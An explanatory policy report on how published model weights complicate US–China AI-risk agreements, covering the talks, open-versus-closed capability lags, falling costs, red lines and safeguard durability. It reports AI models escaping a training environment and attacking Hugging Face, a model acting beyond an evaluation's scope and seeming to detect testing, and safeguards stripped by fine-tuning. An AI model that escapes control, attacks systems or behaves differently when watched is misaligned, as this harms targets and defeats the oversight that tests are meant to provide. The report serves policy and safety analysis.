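# Open-weight AI models as an obstacle to US–China agreements on AI risk

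## What are open weights, and what are the two governments negotiating?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download them. Since May 2026, the United States and China have been setting up talks on the risks of AI. Meanwhile, developers, most of them Chinese, have kept publishing models that are not far behind the best. The two countries lead the world in AI, and their governments have some control over the companies that build it. They have much less control over a model once its weights are published, because no one can recall the copies already downloaded.

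### Weights, and who holds them

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights start as random numbers. In training, the developer's computers run the calculation on enormous amounts of text, measure how far the predictions are from the actual next words, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. If *w* stands for the weights and *L(w)* for the error, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L(w)*, where ∇*L(w)* is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the step size. Later rounds of training use much the same procedure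 to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

Most of what the developer paid for ends up in those numbers. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes large data centers, but the result is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer external drive. Running a model that size takes a server full of specialized chips, but people can rent such servers by the hour.

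With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can record or filter requests and ban accounts. The developer can also quickly change the model or switch it off.

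Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without anyone monitoring its use, keep the same version for years and pass copies on. They can also change the model, because the training step described above works on downloaded weights exactly as it did for the developer. A modest change needs far less computing power than the original training did. Some developers also let API customers train a private variant, but on the developer's servers and under the developer's rules.

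The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and user monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two researchers on AI governance writing in The Wire China in 2026, point to findings that people with small computing budgets and varying expertise could improve open models and direct them toward harm in biology and cybersecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite a July 2024 Biden administration report for the point that users can modify and run a downloaded model without its developer knowing, which makes the original protections hard to maintain.

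That freedom also has defensive uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models hacked Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff fought off the attack with an open model from China, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

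Companies in both countries publish weights. Loke and Casper cite the Chinese models DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. Both American companies keep their strongest models closed. Chinese companies made 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face, even though China bans the site.

Many people in the debate loosely call open-weight models "open source". In software, the term means that programmers publish a program's human-readable code under a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, so that an outsider could see what went into the model and try to rebuild it. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the data to themselves, and some attach licenses that restrict certain users or uses. The published weights are closer to a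 finished program than to its source code. The missing parts make little difference to the risk, since the weights are enough to run and retrain the model. But the loose name does cause trouble in diplomacy. Press reports on the US–China talks mention "open-source tools", which could mean models, ordinary hacking software or both.

### The talks so far

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. They say the conversation drifted toward trade. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*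 calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to that point, and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Official talks then stopped for two years. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a closed model restarted them. On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it to the public. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments might put AI on the agenda for President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on May 14 and 15. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists the three risks in the Journal's report as unexpected behavior by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Neither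 government confirmed that list, and Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's story.

China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, told CNBC after the summit that the talks would look for practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. That aim makes sense for a model like Mythos, whose weights are kept on guarded servers, but once a model's weights are openly released, a criminal group can download them as easily as a university can.

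The first round of the new dialogue was a small part of a larger meeting between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. China's commerce ministry described it as a discussion under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump showed little interest in going further. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

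The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beforehand, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, a plan that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarizes. Afterward, he announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include no agreement on testing or releasing models. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. As of early December, the two presidents are scheduled to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

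The two governments have therefore negotiated little so far. They have announced a dialogue, an alert channel and two statements about human control of military decisions, none of which restricts what a company in either country may train or publish. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep it that way for now. They want experts to exchange technical practices without negotiating, and they warn that Beijing would see any American pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese industry. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually promising subject to start with, because researchers in any country can inspect and test them without trusting the other side. They propose a technical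 working group that could later write shared standards for high-risk releases. The reported agenda item from May suggests that officials have at least considered the subject, but there is no public sign that they have gone further.

### What an agreement could limit

If the two governments did move from dialogue to limits, there are four places where a limit could apply.

The earliest is training. Before the September round, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing development of the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the same thing so that safety research can catch up. Such an agreement might cap the computing power a developer may use in a single training run.

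A limit on release would let developers build a model but not publish its weights. The simplest version is a non-release commitment, in which each state promises that its developers will not release the weights of certain models. The parties would need a release threshold to determine which models are covered, such as a measured level of skill in breaking into computer systems.

Governments could also regulate how AI systems behave by setting behavioral red lines, which are things a system must never do, such as copying itself without permission. Events in the summer of 2026 gave both countries reason to care about this. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and then attacked Hugging Face, and that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

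The last possibility is to limit how AI is used, regardless of which models exist or who holds them. Amodei proposed one such rule to the Security Council in September, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions are use-based commitments, meaning promises by states about their own conduct.

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce when the developer still controls its model. This is especially true of rules on the model's behavior and on what private users may do, because the developer can correct a faulty model and cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Anthropic's experience in June 2026, which MacCarthy and Schonander recount, shows how quickly a developer can restrict access. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions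 in cybersecurity and biology. On June 12 the US government sent it an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public availability. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable but still reserves the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, copies already downloaded abroad would have kept working despite the order.

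A limit on releasing a model depends on the developer holding the only copies, so publishing it even once ends the limit. Limits on training depend mainly on other things, such as chips, data centers and a government's legal authority over its own companies, though each published model gives outsiders a starting point for their own training. A state's promise about its own weapons hardly depends on the developer. The Chinese and American governments decide for themselves whether software may launch their missiles, and a download in a third country does not change who makes that decision.

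The two governments can bind only what they or their developers still control. An agreement signed in Miami could cover the next models that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot train, the weights those companies have kept private, and the conduct of the two states, but it could not withdraw the copies of DeepSeek-v4 or gpt-oss that people around the world already have. Those copies can still do harm, and they are not far out of date. According to Loke and Casper, the lag, or the time an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one could already do, has consistently been a few months.

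## What does a release put permanently beyond an agreement?

Copies that people already hold set a lower limit on what any later agreement can achieve. This limit is the capability floor, the level of capability already public, below which no agreement can push what people are able to do. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No one can recall the copies of a published model.
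2. The people who hold copies can improve them.
3. Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so more people can afford to do it.
4. A later agreement can therefore limit only what lies above the level already public.

### Copies and improvements

An agreement almost certainly cannot recall copies of a model once its weights are published. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates an irreversible risk of misuse.

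A government could still make a published model harder to get by ordering a hosting site to remove the files, and some casual users would give up. But anyone who kept a copy can upload it again from another country, and criminal groups have good reason to keep one. US export rules also exclude most published material.

The last chance to act comes just before publication. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot still controlled the weights at that point. It published them on July 27, according to a separate study of K3 by Anzen Research,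 a group that audits AI models.

Two models from the Chinese company Z.ai suggest that people who download a model's weights can improve them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. In its notes on the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, the company explains that both use the same base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, and that every gain came from post-training, the later rounds that teach a model to carry out tasks. Those rounds more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai writes that this skill "developed faster than we expected". The weights released in June therefore had considerable room for improvement, but Z.ai had staff, data and computing power that most people who download a model lack. A rival laboratory or a state agency might get similar gains, though an amateur probably would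 not.

Holders can also get more from a model without changing its weights, by letting it work for longer. Lyptus Research measured models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours when it could process ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but the method works on any model whose user can pay for the extra computing. This connects the second and third premises, because the same budget buys harder tasks when running a model gets cheaper.

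### How far behind are open models?

The level of capability that open releases put permanently beyond an agreement depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. It measures the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the closed model whose results the open one matches, and counting the months between their release dates.

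One set of tests has 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

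AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. The ranges also have no active defenders. AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly because it did not tune them for the tests.

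Open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months when measured the same way, so the lag has shrunk. AISI did not assume it would stay small. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

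A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

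Averages can make a model look safer than it is, though, since K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate were 10 percent, an attacker who could make 22 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, and on a real network failed attempts might alert the defenders.

GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of K3 and went further. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on its own, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also rate the model highly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage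 attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos. GLM-5.3 seems to have the most worrying of Mythos's abilities without matching it overall.

The gap looks smaller for AI in general. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. In the group's latest general estimate, from May 2026, the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

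The lag probably differs by domain partly because developers put most effort into what customers pay for, which at present is largely programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Another reason may be distillation, training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers it as a possible explanation for K3's weak results. Distillation can pass on only what appears in the closed model's answers, and American developers filter answers about hacking more heavily than answers about ordinary programming.

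Some of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better guide. It is also unclear whether open models lag further behind in cyber than in general. Epoch finds a longer lag in cyber, but CAISI found a shorter one for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber.

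All these recent estimates fall between four and ten months. Negotiators worried about a particular danger would need the figure for that danger, but none of these tests measures the lag in biology, where the harm could be greatest.

### What a freeze would leave in public hands

Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by six months and an agreement takes effect on January 1, 2027. On that day, the best open-weight models can do what the best closed ones could do in July 2026. What happens after that depends on who stops under the agreement and which activities they stop.

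| What stops on January 1, 2027 | Best public models in July 2027 | Best public models in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Frontier of January 2027 | Frontier of July 2027 |
| Closed developers stop training new models | Frontier of January 2027 | Possibly beyond the frozen closed models |
| All developers stop training new models | Frontier of July 2026, plus users' improvements | The same, with more improvements |
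| All developers keep training but stop publishing weights | Frontier of July 2026, plus users' improvements | The same, with closed models 18 months ahead |

A freeze that binds only closed developers does not slow the progress of publicly available models in its first six months. Open developers reach the frozen level when they would have anyway. They can then pass it, after which anyone can download the most capable models in the world.

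If everyone stops training, the public level stays where the frontier was six months before the agreement. In this example, that is the frontier of July 2026, three months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. The agreement could not lower that level, and users would raise it by the methods described above unless the freeze also covered post-training and someone could enforce that. The gains Z.ai got from a single base model suggest they could raise it considerably.

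The weak point of the example is its assumption that the lag would stay constant. Open developers learn from closed ones by studying their products and, in some cases, training on their models' answers. If the closed models stopped improving, open developers would have nothing new to learn from, and catching up might take them longer than six months. But catching up would also be easier in one respect, because the level they had to reach would no longer be rising. No one has seen the frontier stop advancing, so there is no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

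### How fast does the cost fall?

The third premise rests on the rapid fall in the cost of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs *C* today will cost *C*/13ᵗ after *t* years, so one that costs $130,000 now would cost $10,000 after one year and about $770 after two. If that workload were a hacking campaign, it would need a serious backer today, but a teenager could pay for it in two years.

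The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Estimates from other studies also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold on one set of competition mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their numbers as exact. None of the five benchmarks involves breaking into a computer.

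Much of the fall in cost also comes from new models. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Someone who had kept running o3 would have seen little of this saving, because it came from replacing one model with another. People who hold a fixed set of weights gain from cheaper chips and better software for running models, but they get the full 13-fold fall only if someone trains and publishes a more efficient model.

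A training freeze would therefore slow the fall in the price of AI. Roodman and Bye estimate that this price is falling six times as fast as the price of computing power. If they are comparing exponential rates, the price of computing power falls by about a third each year. With no other improvement, the $130,000 workload would still cost about $85,000 after one year and $55,000 after two. Better software would lower the cost further, but probably not to $770.

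If the freeze capped only the largest training runs, developers could still train small models that match existing large ones, and those small models are a main source of the savings. The freeze could then hold back the frontier while existing capabilities kept getting cheaper.

### Who can afford the largest models?

On top of the cost per task, someone has to own or rent the machines. Among the largest open models, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives 743 billion for GLM-5.3's base model. To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in fast memory. At one byte per weight, K3 needs 2.8 terabytes. A top consumer graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so K3 would fill nearly 90 of them and GLM-5.3 about two dozen. Compression can roughly halve those numbers, usually with some loss of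 quality. K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, but this reduces computation, not memory.

Few private individuals can therefore run these models at home. Renting is much easier, since many companies host open models and sell access to them. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either of the Claude models it used. A hosting company has a chance to notice an attacker and cut off the account. Governments could require these companies to check their customers, although an attacker could look for a host in a country without that rule. States and rich criminal groups can buy their own hardware.

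The home user's disadvantage may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The tests mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences between chatbot answers. Small models may take longer to become capable of long attacks on a network, which are more demanding. Still, the finding suggests that a capability reaches people with servers first and people with a good gaming computer some months later. A freeze on training would interrupt this spread too, because new small models also have to be trained.

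### What defenses and later limits can still change

A published model keeps its abilities, but the conditions in which people use it change, especially in cybersecurity, where a flaw is of little use to an attacker once it has been repaired. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models first. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview for this reason, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. As these are repaired, attackers who later download an open model will have fewer of them to exploit.

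Fixes take time to reach users, however, and can even help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model worked backward from each fix to the flaw and built an attack that could read a user's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the user loaded a web page. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner, but institutions that are slow to install updates would remain exposed for longer.

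People in the industry disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to defend the company in July, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* counters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both points are plausible, and they suggest that an old model will lose its value to attackers fastest against well-run targets. The decline could be even slower outside cybersecurity. A vaccine, for example, takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

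The floor also doesn't determine how high capabilities may go. An agreement that leaves K3 in circulation can still keep out a much more dangerous model. When Moonshot published K3, the best closed models could take over their target in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, while K3 could do so in none. A rule against publishing models with that ability, had it been in force that month, would have allowed K3's release. If the skill that Fasano and colleagues observed carries over to ExploitBench, the same rule would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

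## Can rules on AI behavior bind a released model?

Many of the best-known proposals for an international agreement on AI list things that no AI system should do. Rival governments could plausibly agree on such behavioral red lines, since hardly anyone wants software that spreads by itself or helps a stranger build a bioweapon. But a model has no legal duties, so some person or company has to be responsible for what it does. The developer is responsible before the model is released, but it is often hard to say who is responsible afterward.

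### What the red lines forbid

Later proposals borrow from a statement that 24 experts signed in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, the signers included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their designers and regulators about any of this.

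The signatories ruled out power-seeking as an action, but they wrote that no system should "be able to" copy itself or carry out such cyberattacks. This difference in wording matters for open models. A developer can meet a ban on actions by training a model not to take those actions, but a ban on abilities is far harder to meet because the model must be incapable of the act even when a user wants it. On a strict reading, published models may already break the rule on cyberattacks. From tests on a simulated network, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it to and given it initial access.

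The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organizers endorse no particular line, but their examples include bans on systems that can replicate themselves without human authorization, systems that people cannot immediately shut down, and the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, is one of the more than 90 organizations that signed, but signing does not commit it to any of the examples.

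A year later, national leaders took up the subject in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on September 21. It leaves out the list of forbidden behaviors, asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asks UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross certain capability levels. The published list of signatories includes neither the United States nor China, and the text does not mention open weights. Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which had organized the Global Call, narrowed their own request. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) focuses on recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself, and urges governments to start negotiating a common threshold that independent experts would verify.

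### Following one rule through two models

The ban on unauthorized self-copying is a good example because it is among the easiest to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with the ban on power-seeking. Copying involves identifiable actions, whereas a system may request more computing power only to finish a user's task.

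| Stage | Who can enforce the rule on a closed model | Who can enforce it on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The developer |
| Testing before release | The developer and outside testers | The same people, but users can later change the model |
| Guarding the weights | The developer | No one, since anyone can download them |
| Monitoring use | The developer | A hosting company, if the user has one |
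| Correcting a fault | The developer | The developer can publish a new version, but users may keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The developer | No one |

The developer of a closed model can train it not to copy itself and test whether it tries. To copy itself, the model would also have to steal its weights from guarded servers. If it tried this while working for a customer, the developer might see the attempt in its records, stop the task and withdraw the model while engineers looked for the cause.

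A developer can train and test an open-weight model before release, but it loses control of the model when it publishes the weights. UK AISI describes this loss as permanent but also sees benefits in it, because users get a model that no provider can alter or discontinue, and researchers can do safety work that requires the weights.

Open weights also make self-copying easier. A model running as an agent, meaning it can use a computer and take actions by itself, could rent a server and download its own weights from a public site without stealing anything. The phrase "explicit human approval" loses much of its meaning too. Approval for a closed model would have to come from the developer, who holds the only copies, but anyone who runs an open model can approve. A person who tells an agent to spread copies of itself across the internet has given explicit approval, and may well have given assistance.

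The rule still has some effect after release. Many people who download a model don't want to make it dangerous, and the weights they download include whatever restraint the developer trained into them. This could prevent accidents in which a model copies itself without being asked, but it offers little protection against someone who wants the model to copy itself.

### How well do safeguards survive?

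Kimi K3 seems to have had little protection against being used for hacking even before its weights were released. In their July test, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations or helping to develop working attacks on software. People who downloaded the weights later that month therefore had few cyber safeguards to remove.

The testers looked only at cyber, so the finding doesn't cover how K3 handles biology questions. It also doesn't show that American models refuse more, because the testers had turned off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full abilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, but if an American company published a model's weights, the safeguards would not come with them.

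Anzen Research found that some of the refusals it measured in K3 came from the hosting company's filters, which are not included when someone downloads the weights. In nearly every case, K3 also showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and its rates of some kinds of bad behavior changed several-fold between two configurations. Anzen is a little-known group, but it has published its records so that others can check them. If its findings are right, a good test result before release is weak evidence of how a model will behave when other people run it on their own computers.

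Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined attacker could do with a model that had safeguards by training it to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. After this training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

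OpenAI's researchers then trained gpt-oss further in biology and hacking and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field.

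OpenAI judged that the release carried little marginal risk, meaning that it added little to the harm existing models already allow. The marginal risk may have been even smaller than the comparison suggests, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model was not very dangerous even without its safeguards, and that argument gets weaker as open models improve.

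A more durable protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of them, about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

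The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but on questions about biology relevant to weapons, they scored no better than chance in the harder of two test formats. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The safeguards developers usually add after the main training fail within several hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the strongest of the usual safeguards, which means a user can break a model's protections without meaning to. The filtered models withstood this retraining too.

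Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard helped, but no defense worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents could read them directly, so the model adds less in such cases. Their questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon maker needs.

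It is unclear how well filtering works on frontier models. K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a more capable model may be able to work out the missing facts from the science left in its training data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues could find no effect, since the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the cut. The most likely reason is that OpenAI removed too little, because a fact that appears in many documents will usually still appear in the half that remains.

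Filtering also suits some red lines much better than others. Help with biological weapons depends partly on specialized knowledge that most users never need. To copy itself, however, a model needs ordinary skills, such as moving files, renting a server and starting a program. Hacking also draws largely on ordinary skills, the ones programmers use to find and fix their own mistakes. Customers pay for agents with these skills, so a developer that removed them all would lose most of its product's commercial value.

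### Turning a red line into a duty

Supporters of red lines have a good reply to this, which is to put the duty on people rather than on the model. A bridge safety code binds the engineers who design the bridge and the authority that runs it. A red line could likewise bind developers before release, the companies that host a model afterward, or whoever turns it into an agent.

The most common version of such a rule puts a duty on developers. A later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would make frontier developers demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, similarly calls for a ban on designing systems so that they can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Such a duty would apply while the developer can still change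 the model or decide not to publish it. An open model should have to pass the tests with its safeguards removed, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because attackers have no reason to use the version with safeguards.

The OECD post says developers "probably" cannot show that today's language models will never cross a red line, but it recommends requiring them to show it anyway. Regulators do the same with nuclear power, where an operator has to show that a plant is safe even if nobody yet knows how to build one that is safe enough. For a closed model, a regulator might accept monitoring and a working off switch as part of the proof. The developer of an open model can offer neither, so a strict duty would in practice forbid it to publish any model capable of copying itself. The rule would therefore restrict mostly open developers, even if its wording were neutral. It would also do nothing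 about the models people already have, or about improvements that users make later.

Governments could choose milder rules that still allow open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, expects that if Beijing became more worried about biological risks, it might require developers to leave key information out of training data or to train models to refuse. China's rules on generative AI already cover the stages from training data to online services. On the evidence above, leaving information out of the training data would remain partly effective after a release, while refusal training would work only until someone decided to remove it.

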